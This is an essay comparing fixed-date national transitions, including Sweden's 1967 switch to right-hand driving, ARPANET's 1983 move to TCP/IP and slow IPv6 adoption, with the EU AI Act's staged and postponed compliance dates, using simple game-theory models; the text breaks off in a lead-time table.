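# What fixed-date national technical transitions teach about staged AI regulation

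## What a fixed-date transition is, and why it is compared with AI regulation

A fixed-date transition is a change of technical system or practice that a whole country or industry must make by a date set in advance. In 1967, Sweden's drivers moved overnight from the left side of the road to the right, and in 2009, full-power television stations in the United States switched off their analogue signals. Governments tend to set such a date when a change would otherwise take decades, often because no single person or firm gains much by going first.

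The European Union now uses dates in a similar way for artificial intelligence. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, introduces duties for AI companies in stages, each with its own date. In July 2026, less than four weeks before the most demanding stage was due to begin, EU legislators postponed it by sixteen months for one group of AI systems and by a year for another. Anyone who sets such dates has to judge how much warning people need and what to do if they are not ready in time. Governments have made these judgements before, both well and badly.

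### Switch dates and compliance dates

The word "deadline" covers two different arrangements. One is a switch date, when everyone must change at the same moment because old and new practice cannot coexist. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is one of the clearest examples. Having some drivers keep left while others keep right is far more dangerous than either rule, so nobody could sensibly change a week early or late.

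A compliance date is a date from which each firm must separately meet a requirement, whatever the others do. The US Congress set such dates in 1970, when it ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in the exhaust of new cars by about 90 per cent within five or six years. A Ford that met the limit was just as clean and legal if General Motors missed it, though Ford might have lost money to General Motors in the meantime. The weakness of compliance dates is that a firm that ignores one has lower costs until a regulator catches it, whereas a driver on the wrong side of the road is in danger within minutes.

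The switch to digital television falls somewhere between the two. Broadcasters sent out analogue and digital signals side by side for years, so households could buy a digital receiver whenever they liked, but on the last day the analogue signal ended at once for everyone within a transmitter's reach. The year 2000 problem is more unusual because nobody chose the date. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Each organisation had to repair its own systems, and no parliament could postpone the deadline.

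Some of these dates held and others moved, in one case by several years:

| Transition | Decision | First date set | Date it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: driving on the right | Parliament, 1963 | 1967 | 3 September 1967 |
| United States: cleaner exhaust from new cars | Congress, 1970 | Model years 1975 and 1976 | Model years 1980 and 1981, with a weaker limit for nitrogen oxides |
| United States: end of full-power analogue television | Congress, 1997 | 31 December 2006, with an exception if too few households were ready | 12 June 2009 |
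| United Kingdom: end of analogue television | Government, 2005 | 2008 to 2012, region by region | 2008 to October 2012, after a first town in 2007 |
| Year 2000 computer repairs | None; the calendar set the date | 1 January 2000 | 1 January 2000 |
| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk AI systems | EU legislators, 2024 | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Not yet; now due on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

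Whether a transition met its date depends partly on which announcement it is measured against. Britain finished its television switchover two years after the 2006 to 2010 window that ministers had spoken of in 1999, but on time by the binding decision of 2005. The binding decision is the better starting point because that is when people first have good reason to spend money on preparing.

Five features of a transition affect how it goes. The first is lead time, the time between the binding decision and the date the rule applies. The second is public preparation, which means telling people what will change and helping them get ready. For television, this included getting them to buy equipment. The third is industry readiness, meaning whether firms and their suppliers have the parts, trained staff and tested systems they need by the date. The fourth is the design of the date. A government can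 fix it outright or make it a conditional date, which takes effect only once a stated test of readiness is met. It can also add a backstop date, after which the rule applies even if the test has not been met. The fifth is enforcement, which includes penalties and any grace period, a time after the date when the rule applies but the authorities withhold or reduce penalties.

A transition counts as a success if the date held, disruption was small and the change lasted. A transition can meet some of these criteria and miss others. American television missed its first date by nearly two and a half years, but nobody has tried to bring analogue broadcasting back. Carmakers missed their first date by at least five years, but they still made the cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. These criteria don't measure whether the change was worth making, since a government can carry out a pointless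 reform smoothly.

### Staged AI regulation and its terms

Staged AI regulation is a single law whose duties start on different dates. EU legislators describe the AI Act's application as "staggered" in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates. Bans on certain practices came first, in February 2025, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products come last, in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. These are all compliance dates, and a company that sells recruitment software can meet its duties on time whether or not its rivals do.

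Most of the argument over the dates concerns high-risk AI systems. Under the legal test, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk by two routes. One is through existing product law, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that product must also pass a check by an outside body before sale. The 2026 amendment clarified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes software that only makes a machine more convenient to use.

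The other route to the high-risk label is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, among them biometric identification and recruitment. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may decide for itself that the exception applies, but it must record its reasons before sale and register the system.

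High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets them. Often the provider does this itself. In other cases it needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess only certain types of AI system. According to the preamble to the amending law, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can currently need a notified body, so the maker of recruitment software checks its own product.

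The legal requirements are broad, so a provider may be unsure what adequate human oversight, for example, consists of. Harmonised standards are meant to answer such questions. European standards organisations write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which reviews each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the product falls short. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement. A provider can also comply without a standard, but it has to interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation.

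The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, went through these steps in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption by CEN and CENELEC, two of the standards organisations, to 12 July. It became applicable on 14 October, once the Commission's decision had appeared in the Official Journal. The finished text therefore took three months to gain legal force.

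General-purpose AI models fall under separate rules with an earlier date. The Act defines these as models, such as large language models, that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their makers sell them. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The duties apply to the model, whatever anyone later builds with it. If a firm builds recruitment software on a large language model, the model's maker is responsible for the model and the firm is responsible for the software. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. The Commission points their makers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

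These arrangements are much of the reason AI regulation is compared with older transitions. A household could not watch digital television until factories had made enough receivers and someone had dealt with its roof aerial. Similarly, a company that puts AI into medical devices may need a notified body with time to assess them and wants a standard to follow, but it can supply neither itself. EU legislators said they agreed to the 2026 postponement because standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

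### Reasoning from a few chosen cases

Others have looked to earlier regulation for lessons about AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) covers commercial flight and biotechnology, and Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) covers the US telecommunications law of 1996. The online essay *Y2K* uses one of the fixed-date cases, presenting the year 2000 repairs as a model for people worried about advanced AI.

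The six cases are a small, non-random sample. Researchers know them well because they left good records, whereas transitions that governments quietly drop leave far fewer. Sweden rejected switching to driving on the right several times before 1963, once by a wide margin in a referendum. If the last proposal had failed too, hardly anyone abroad would now write about Swedish road rules. The cases therefore cannot show what share of fixed dates are met or prove that any one feature brings success. Even if every well-recorded success had years of lead time, some of the forgotten failures may have had it too.

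The features also tend to occur together. Sweden carried out publicity and roadworks during its four years of lead time, so this single case cannot show how much each contributed.

Even good records can leave open whether preparation prevented a disaster, as the year 2000 problem shows. Very little went badly wrong on the day. Sceptics point out that countries and companies that had done little to prepare also had few problems, and conclude that the danger was never serious. *Y2K* contrasts this view with that of Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led teams of consultants on the repairs. Thomas argues that latecomers benefited from what others had spent earlier. By then, suppliers had corrected their products and automated tools had greatly improved. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and forecasters expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998, but the better tools cut it to a few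 pennies.

Tests before the date support Thomas on one point. When the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out. This was a real fault, and engineers found it because they tested for it. It is harder to tell how much of the worldwide spending was necessary, because an uneventful New Year's Day is consistent with both necessary and excessive spending.

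A handful of cases is better suited to showing how something works than how often it works. We can trace why a particular country kept to its date, then ask whether the same cause is present in AI regulation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and concluded that a comparison can be worth making even if the two fields are not closely similar. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI, and why, is useful too. Sweden's traffic change may be most instructive for how it differs from AI regulation. Swedish drivers wanted to be on the same side of the road as everybody else, whereas an AI company may most want its competitors to follow a costly safety rule while it does not.

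## What a common date does that persuasion does not

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for the Swedish driver's situation and a different one for a company that hopes its rivals will bear a cost it avoids. In each, two players would both gain if they changed together. An announced date solves the drivers' problem but does not help the companies.

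### Two drivers and two firms

Suppose two drivers will meet on a narrow road in a country where everybody keeps left, and keeping right would be slightly better for both, perhaps because the neighbouring countries do so. Each cell of the table shows driver A's payoff first and driver B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 2, 2 | −10, −10 |
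| A keeps right | −10, −10 | 3, 3 |

Neither driver wants to be the only one to change. If driver B keeps left, driver A gets a payoff of 2 by keeping left and −10 by moving to the right. If B keeps right, A does best by keeping right too. So "everyone left" and "everyone right" are both stable, and a country can stay with the worse of the two for decades even though nobody prefers it. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

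A's choice depends on the probability p that B changes. Keeping right gives A an average payoff of 3p − 10(1 − p), and keeping left gives 2(1 − p) − 10p, so keeping right is better when p is above 0.48. Suppose a campaign convinces both drivers that keeping right is much better than they had thought, which raises the payoff in the bottom right cell from 3 to 5. The threshold falls only to about 0.44. So a driver who fully believes the campaign will still keep left if oncoming cars are likely to do so.

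A date changes p itself. Once the government has announced the day, and A expects B to have heard of it and to take it seriously, p goes from near zero to near one and A changes out of self-interest. The rule is then self-enforcing, because each party wants to follow it once it expects the others to. Some drivers will forget on the first morning, but nobody gains by cheating.

Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure that costs 4. Each adoption makes a scandalous accident less likely, which preserves public trust worth 3 to each firm. If both adopt, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one adopts, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, while its rival gets 3 without paying anything.

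| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A skips | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by skipping the measure. B is in the same position, so both skip it and get 0, though each would get 2 if both took it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. Many people fear that rivalry between AI companies works this way.

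Suppose the two firms agree to adopt the measure on 1 January, and each is certain that the other will keep its word. That certainty would be enough for the drivers, but A still gets 3 by skipping and 2 by adopting. A would adopt if the expected penalty for skipping were more than 1. If inspectors catch half of those who skip, the fine has to exceed 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. Adopting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the date only sets when inspections begin. Firms that deal with each other for years may also keep a promise because they fear other penalties, such as retaliation or lost customers.

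### Why a better standard may not spread

Drivers cannot switch sides of the road one at a time, but a technical standard can spread gradually, so it is less obvious why a better one would need a date. In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation*, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of sharing a standard could not trap an industry in an inferior one if firms had complete information and identical preferences, because one firm could safely switch first. Say two firms earn 2 each on the old standard and 3 each if both use the new one, while a firm alone on the new one earns 0. If A knows that B's figures are the same, A can switch and be sure that B will follow.

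When firms are unsure of each other's preferences, they can again get stuck on the old standard, a result Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". A may suspect that B is content with the old standard and will keep it. If A puts the chance of this above one in three, switching is worth less than 2 on average, so A waits. B may be waiting for the same reason, although both would like to change. They could tell each other so, but a statement of intent is easy to make and easy to abandon. A binding date gives A a stronger reason to expect B to switch.

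Gradual change also gives people a reason to let others go first, because the first users of a new standard can exchange little with anyone until others join them, whereas the last to arrive find everything working. Industries can also switch too readily, which economists call excess momentum. Early movers draw the rest along and strand people who had good reason to stay with the old system. A government that imposes a date can make the same mistake.

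The loss from inertia is hard to measure because nobody can observe the faster transition that did not happen. In *Estimating the Costs of Standardization*, Caoui estimated it for the cinema industry's move from 35mm film to digital. A digital projector was of little use to a cinema until distributors supplied digital films, and distributors had little reason to supply them until enough cinemas had projectors. Caoui modelled both sides' decisions, fitted the model to the industry's record and simulated alternatives. Excess inertia made the total surplus (benefits less costs) 16 per cent smaller than on the best possible path. Network effects, the dependence of each side on the other's adoption, explained 41 per cent of that loss. On these estimates, a date that only aligned expectations would have recovered less than half of the loss.

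### ARPANET, 1 January 1983

The US Department of Defense began installing ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969. Its computers, called hosts, exchanged data under a set of rules, or protocol, called NCP. The Internet Society's *Final report on TCP/IP migration in 1983* (2016) recounts that NCP did not suit the radio and satellite networks the department's researchers wanted to connect, and that the addresses allowed for only 256 hosts. The replacement was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols the internet still runs on. A host with only NCP could not exchange data directly with a host that had only TCP/IP.

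In April 1980 a Pentagon directive made TCP and IP the standard for military networks. Three months later Major Joseph Haughney of the Defense Communications Agency, which ran ARPANET, told the sites in *ARPANET Newsletter* that they would have to replace NCP over the next three years and might want to start budgeting for the software (Haughney, 1980). Haverty (2025), an engineer who wrote one of the early versions of TCP, recalls in *Correct name for early TCP/IP working group?* that Haughney also chose 1 January 1983 as the date for the switch.

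*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981; RFC 801) set out the timetable in November 1981. Every host organisation had to start converting by January 1982. Most hosts were to be using TCP/IP by July, and the last was to finish in November, little more than a month before the operator removed NCP. In the meantime, a few relay hosts with both protocols would pass mail, files and remote logins between NCP-only and TCP-only hosts.

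Postel worried that users would overload the relays, and made an estimate that he called "rather speculative". He multiplied the expected number of NCP-only hosts by the expected number of TCP-only hosts. The product was 356 (178 × 2) for January 1982, peaked at 3,825 (85 × 45) in September, and fell to zero on the last day of the year. If the 200 hosts had split at once into two equal groups, it would have been 10,000. His estimates were far lower because he expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, and those hosts needed no relay. Running both also removed most of the disadvantage of adopting TCP early, since such a host could still reach every other host.

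The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody has to finish the transition. Some people on the network also believed there was no technical way to force anyone to. Postel replied in November 1981 that a simple modification to the IMPs, the small computers that carried ARPANET's traffic between sites, would let them discard everything sent under NCP. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* reproduces his email.

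The agency tried this out in 1982. Its newsletters announced that NCP would be shut off for four hours on 1 October, for 24 hours on 15 November and for 48 hours on 13 and 14 December. A host without TCP/IP could not use the network during these periods. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, remembered only two such trials in a mailing-list message, *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, and wrote that their purpose was "to show we could do it" (Cerf 2009). On 3 December, after talks with the agency, Muuss (1982) reported in *TCP/IP Conversion Date* that the conversion date was "rock solid".

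The hosts were far behind the timetable. On 23 December Howard Wactlar of Carnegie Mellon University warned colleagues, in a notice preserved in the *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, that conversion was "far from complete at all sites". The university had reasonably stable TCP/IP connections with only five other sites. The software for one of its operating systems had come out on 15 December, and it had no estimate of when software for another would be ready.

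By then, a site could ask the agency for an exemption if it justified the need, gave a schedule for its conversion, named the source of its new software if known, and listed the hosts it had to reach. Sites without an exemption lost NCP on 1 January. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, quotes Andrew Malis, who wrote the filter that blocked it. Malis spent New Year's Day in the network's operations centre, switching off unapproved hosts one by one and taking calls from unhappy site managers.

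On 13 January the agency reported, in the newsletter Haughney had started, that the change had taken place as scheduled with relatively few exemptions. The attached list of exemptions has 44 addresses, two of them test ports. More than half had to convert by 1 February, four had until 1 May, and one had no date. The list includes hosts at MIT and Stanford and the computer of the Network Information Center, which distributed the newsletter.

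Weekly surveys make it possible to see what the date did. David Smallberg tried to connect over TCP to the hosts of the whole internet, which by then included other networks besides ARPANET. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, list how many hosts accepted a connection for each of three services:

| Survey | Remote login | File transfer | Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
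| 7 December 1982 | 83 | 70 | 63 |
| 28 December 1982 | 95 | 80 | 72 |
| 4 January 1983 | 151 | 132 | 124 |
| 25 January 1983 | 182 | 165 | 159 |
| 22 February 1983 | 190 | 181 | 178 |

There were between 314 and 325 hosts in all on these dates, and about 11 per cent of them did not offer such services to anyone. At the end of December, by when Postel's timetable required every host to have converted, 30 per cent accepted a remote login over TCP. A week later 48 per cent did. The count had risen by only 12 in the three weeks before the shut-off, then by 56 in the week of the shut-off. Some of those 56 may have had the software ready and waited until they needed it, but the shut-off still made them use it.

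The difficulty of the change varied by site. Braden (2013) recalled in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet* that the day was "pretty much a non-event" at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the main computer had run TCP/IP for years. The operations manager of another Californian institute worked around the clock for several days to fix faults. A few sites were cut off for as long as three months, according to Living Internet. The University of Delaware went on forwarding mail between old and new hosts, although Postel had meant all relaying to end on 1 January. McKenzie dates the end of the conversion to June 1983.

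The shut-off was a stronger measure than an announcement. It turns the 2s in the top left cell of the drivers' table into −10s, because two hosts that both kept NCP could no longer reach each other either. A host without an exemption would now be cut off if it kept NCP, whatever the others did. If it changed, it could reach every host that had also changed, and dozens already had. The agency did not have to rely on each site's guess about whether the others would be ready, and in December 1982 a sensible guess would have been that they would not.

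### IPv6, which has no date

The version of IP that ARPANET adopted, now called IPv4, allows for about 4 billion addresses. That seemed plentiful in 1983, but the internet outgrew it. The engineers who set the internet's standards recommended a successor, IPv6, in January 1995 and published a full specification in December 1998. IPv6 has a practically unlimited supply of addresses. Like NCP and TCP/IP, IPv4 and IPv6 are not directly compatible, but this time nobody set a date to end the old protocol.

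Google has measured the share of its users who connect over IPv6 since 2008. The share was below 1 per cent in mid-2012 and around 10 per cent at the start of 2016, and since 2018 it has grown by roughly 10 percentage points every three years. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that it reached 49.56 per cent in June 2025 and first passed half, at 50.10 per cent, on 28 March 2026, more than 27 years after the IPv6 specification. The share was 73 per cent in France and 72 per cent in India, but 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt.

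Other measurements are lower. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the worldwide share at 42 per cent in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). It tests users' connections through online advertisements and weights each country by its number of internet users.

Both figures count people, not data. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 carried only about 10 per cent of traffic at Seattle's internet exchange, where networks hand data to each other. This probably understates IPv6 use, because large companies that have adopted it, such as Google and Meta, keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

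APNIC does not regard the slow spread of IPv6 as a failure. The internet is no "command economy", and providers that had paid for IPv4 equipment wanted a return on it. They coped with the shortage of IPv4 addresses by letting many customers share one. Newcomers had no such investment to protect, and some, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

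This is close to what the theory of excess inertia predicts. A provider that adds IPv6 must also keep IPv4 as long as some websites and customers have nothing else. It pays for both systems now and saves the cost of the old one only after others have moved.

### Testing the contrast

The two cases seem to be strong evidence for setting dates. ARPANET finished its transition about a year and a half after Postel published the timetable, while IPv6 has taken decades to reach half of Google's users. The Internet Society concluded in 2016 that the prospect of disconnection had got people to switch in 1983 and could do so again for IPv6.

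But ARPANET and today's internet differ in far more than the date. When Postel wrote, ARPANET had about 200 hosts and a single operator, which answered to the Department of Defense and controlled every IMP. Today's internet has billions of users and tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and no one can discard IPv4 traffic everywhere. Kerner argues in *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* that scale alone now makes any change of protocol slow and gradual. Switching off NCP inconvenienced a few dozen research sites for some weeks, whereas switching off IPv4 today would disconnect around half the world's users.

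NCP was also less adequate than IPv4. It could not serve the new radio and satellite networks, whereas address sharing has kept IPv4 usable. The 1983 deadline followed a long effort of persuasion and engineering. Cerf had spent almost five years getting people to write TCP/IP for as many operating systems as possible, and he began to press for a compulsory change only once those versions existed. Wactlar's notice suggests that they were less finished than Cerf remembered, but most sites did not have to start from nothing.

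A comparison of ARPANET with IPv6 therefore cannot isolate what a date contributes. The weekly surveys are better evidence, because the network's size, ownership and technology were the same on 28 December and 4 January, and the main difference was the filter. Networks without a filter also provide a hint. Partridge (2020), in *Question*, understood that some parts of the military ran separate networks on ARPANET technology and kept NCP on them for some time after 1983. These networks had less reason to change, since they were not connected to anyone who had.

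We don't know what would have happened if the agency had set the date but never blocked the old protocol. The sites had known the date for more than a year and had gone through the trial shut-offs, but most were still not using TCP/IP in the last week of December. Malis said the managers who telephoned him on New Year's Day had been "warned many times".

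## Lead time: how Sweden used four years to change the side of the road

Sweden was far better prepared for its date than most ARPANET sites had been for theirs. It spent more than four years preparing to move its traffic to the right, and by the morning of the switch the buses had doors on the correct side and the new signs were up. Whether it needed all that time depends on which jobs took longest, and some jobs would have gone worse if started early.

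### A decision against the referendum

Swedish travellers had kept left since at least 1734. By the 1950s, Norway and Finland, Sweden's only land neighbours, both drove on the right. About 95 per cent of cars in Sweden also had the steering wheel on the left, as cars built for right-hand traffic do, according to Kommunikationsdepartementet's *Högertrafik* (1954), a report by a communications ministry committee. Most Swedish drivers therefore sat next to the kerb and could not see past a lorry without pulling well out into the road.

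Experts recommended a change in 1935 and again in 1940, but neither report led to a bill. On 16 October 1955 the government put the question to an advisory referendum. *Utlåtande i anledning av väckt motion om uppskov med övergången till högertrafik* (1967), a report by Tredje lagutskottet, one of Parliament's law committees, gives the official count as 2,139,996 votes for the left (82.9 per cent) and 400,061 for the right, on a turnout of about 53 per cent. Support for the change had doubled by October 1959, but a poll quoted in a motion to Riksdagen (1961), the Swedish Parliament, still found 68 per cent against it and 32 per cent for it.

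In May 1963 Parliament voted by almost six to one to switch to driving on the right. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968), Baldwin, an American highway official who was in Stockholm for the change, lists pressure from the Council of Europe and growing border traffic among the reasons for the vote. In 1955, 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish frontier, and forecasters expected 15 to 20 million by 1970.

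The government's bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963) gave only the year of the change, 1967. It excluded railways and underground trains, which have their own tracks and could keep running on the left. On the same day, the government proposed a special vehicle tax to pay for the work, so Parliament could consider the change and its funding together. The tax ran from 1964 to 1967, at 20 kronor for a motorcycle, 40 for a light vehicle and 75 for anything above 1,100 kilograms.

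Parliament let the government choose the day, and on 18 December 1964 the government chose Sunday 3 September 1967 (Tredje lagutskottet, *Utlåtande i anledning av Kungl. Maj:ts proposition angående trafikstopp och trafikförbud*, 1966). People had nearly 52 months' notice of the change but only about 32 months' notice of the exact date.

A national commission of six, headed by Gösta Hall, ran the preparations. Two groups of ten advised it, one on technical and economic questions and the other on safety. Its staff had separate sections for roads, vehicles, law, information and other matters. Commercial Motor reported in April 1964 on a lecture Hall gave about the plans.

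### From bus doors to arrowheads

Private cars needed almost nothing. Owners had to replace headlamps that threw their light towards the wrong side, and this was the only cost they met directly. Buses were much harder. About 7,000 were in service, and those built before 1963 had their doors on the left, so that passengers would have stepped out into the middle of the road after the change. By September 1967 the fleet had grown to 7,700, partly because several cities used the occasion to scrap tram lines. Baldwin breaks it down as follows:

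| Buses in service after the change | Number |
|---|---|
| New, for right-hand traffic only | 2,520 |
| New, with doors on both sides | 1,500 |
| Old, with new doors on the right | 2,900 |
| Old, fully rebuilt as a mirror image | 630 |
| Old, already with doors on both sides | 150 |

Buses with doors on both sides could run both before and after the switch, so companies could introduce them gradually. More than half of the new buses replaced vehicles that the companies would have retired by then anyway, and only about 1,000 buses left service at least a year early.

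Towns and regional road authorities drew up plans for their streets and sent them to the commission. They did most of the heavy reconstruction in advance. Some jobs had to wait, such as removing the tram platforms, which passengers needed until the last tram ran a few hours before the change.

Road crews put up or replaced about 220,000 signs, according to Baldwin. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* gives the number as 360,000, but Baldwin's figure is safer because he wrote within months of the switch. Many of the new signs went up on the right while the old ones still stood on the left, partly so that drivers could get used to them before they had anything else to learn. Crews covered direction arrows for right-hand traffic until the day of the switch because they would have sent people the wrong way.

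Sweden had to change about 800 sets of traffic lights, 175 of them in Stockholm. Many of Stockholm's lights responded to waiting cars through detectors, which crews could not sensibly move to the right while traffic still kept left. Most of the city's lights therefore ran on fixed timings at first, without the coordination that gives drivers a run of greens. The old road markings were yellow, so painters made the new ones white, and drivers obeyed yellow until the changeover and white after it. On some arrows, the painters did only the shafts in advance and added the heads on the last day.

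The commission chose five in the morning because it would be light and few people would need to travel. It proposed to ban most motor traffic nationwide from one o'clock until six, and to stop almost all other traffic for the ten minutes before five. The ten-minute stop allowed for differences between clocks and gave drivers still on the road time to change sides. The interruption lasted five hours in most of Sweden and 28 hours in Stockholm.

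Speed limits caused more argument. The commission wanted 30 kilometres an hour in built-up areas and 60 elsewhere for three days, then 40 and 70. Tredje lagutskottet collected replies from 29 authorities and organisations, and most objected, above all to the 30. The local transport association said that many city buses had automatic gearboxes that changed between two kinds of drive at 25 to 35 kilometres an hour, so a bus held at 30 would keep switching back and forth. The national police board warned that officers would be too busy directing traffic to check speeds. Unlike the rule to keep right, a very low speed limit was not self-enforcing. Towns were given a limit of 40 from the start. Elsewhere the limit was 60 for two days and then 70, with 90 on motorways, and by the end of October the general rural limit had risen to 80.

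In the first days, nearly 150,000 volunteers, including teenagers and soldiers, stood at both ends of busy crossings to remind pedestrians to look left first instead of right. They wore white cuffs and had no police powers.

### Practice that made drivers worse

The commission's scientists considered using part of the four years to let drivers practise on the right, but decided against it after testing the idea in simulated driving. One group drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, and made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left throughout. Drivers trained in advance would have had to switch sides in the same way, because they would have driven home on the left after each lesson on the right. A survey of Swedes who had driven in right-hand traffic abroad and then returned supported this result. Baldwin gives no error rates or numbers of drivers, so it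 is hard to say how large the harm was.

In a related experiment, drivers who moved to an unfamiliar environment at the moment of the change made fewer errors than those who stayed, but made more errors when they returned home. The scientists therefore did not recommend that people move to new surroundings after the date of the change. An adviser to the 1940 committee had similarly thought that a driver was more likely to fall back into the old habit in an emergency on his usual roads than on a trip abroad.

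These findings applied to habits, not knowledge. A survey in late 1965 and early 1966 found that children and adults knew the existing traffic law, signs and safe practice poorly, and there was no reason to wait until September 1967 to correct this. The commission ran a programme on behaviour in traffic in autumn 1966 and one on the rules from January to April 1967. Instruction in the change itself was brief. The autumn school term began early, on 24 August, with two days for preparing teachers. Pupils had lessons on right-hand traffic on 28 and 29 August, ending with a standard test. Teachers marked the test and gave further lessons on 1 September, before the change that Sunday.

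The 1954 committee had preferred to make the change in early June, because fewer buses and trams ran in the cities in summer and the workshops could finish some of the conversion afterwards. The government chose September instead, partly so that schools, employers and the press could keep teaching people after the change. The physical work could be spread over years, but the teaching had to happen shortly before and after the change.

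Even so, the average driver drifted back to the left at least once, according to a survey by a committee of the commission. In October, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the change. One Swedish psychologist expected some people in the country to keep the old reflexes until 2020.

### What happened to accidents

The 1940 committee had thought a rise in accidents was unavoidable. In the first two months, fatal accidents were far below the usual rate for the season, and accidents of all kinds were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were above average in the first few weeks. Traffic fell too slightly to explain the lower totals.

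Popular accounts say that motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent, but they disagree about how long this lasted. MoneyWeek reports that claims returned to normal after two years. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* says that accidents returned to their earlier level within six weeks, but also that they did so by 1969. Insurance claims mostly concern minor damage to cars, so we can't learn much about deaths from either account.

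According to Popular Science, road deaths in Sweden fell 18 per cent, from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967. Swedes drove on the right for only the last four months of 1967. If deaths would otherwise have stayed at the 1965 level and been spread evenly over the year, the switch could account for the whole fall only if it prevented more than half of the deaths expected in those four months. Some of the improvement probably came earlier in the year, when the information campaign was running and new rules already required pedestrians to obey signals. Deaths crept up again in the following years, while deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling.

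Everybody seems to have driven carefully for some weeks or months after the change, because each driver expected the others to make mistakes. The lasting effect seems to have come from having the driver on the correct side of the car. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimated this effect with a reversed form of synthetic control, a method that usually matches countries before an event and compares them afterwards. He built a weighted mixture of other European countries that matched Sweden in the years after 1967, when they all drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left, and then compared Sweden with that mixture in the years before. He concluded that right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

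Under this method, any lasting improvement particular to Sweden that began around 1967 counts as an effect of the switch, but Sweden made many other changes at the time. Stockholm alone got more one-way streets, rebuilt junctions and a new stretch of motorway, and Baldwin doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of the switch there. Roesel told Popular Science that the switch was the likely cause, more than the lower speeds or other safety measures. His explanation, the blind spot when overtaking, implies a permanent gain. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size of 30 per cent.

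A report from Sweden's road research institute found that some groups of road users knew the rules less well in the 1970s than just after the change (*Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976* (1978)). Better roads and vehicles made up for much of this decline.

### The longest chain sets the lead time

How long Sweden needed depended on the order of the jobs as well as their durations, because some jobs could not begin until others had ended. Suppose a country must finish eight jobs before it changes sides of the road. Their order resembles Sweden's, but the durations are invented.

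| Job | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| A. Set rules for compensating bus companies | 10 | The decision |
| B. Agree a plan with each company | 12 | A |
| C. Build and convert buses | 24 | B |
| D. Plan the street works | 8 | The decision |
| E. Rebuild junctions | 18 | D |
| F. Make and put up signs | 12 | D |
| G. Write teaching material | 6 | The decision |
| H. Teach the public | 2 | G |

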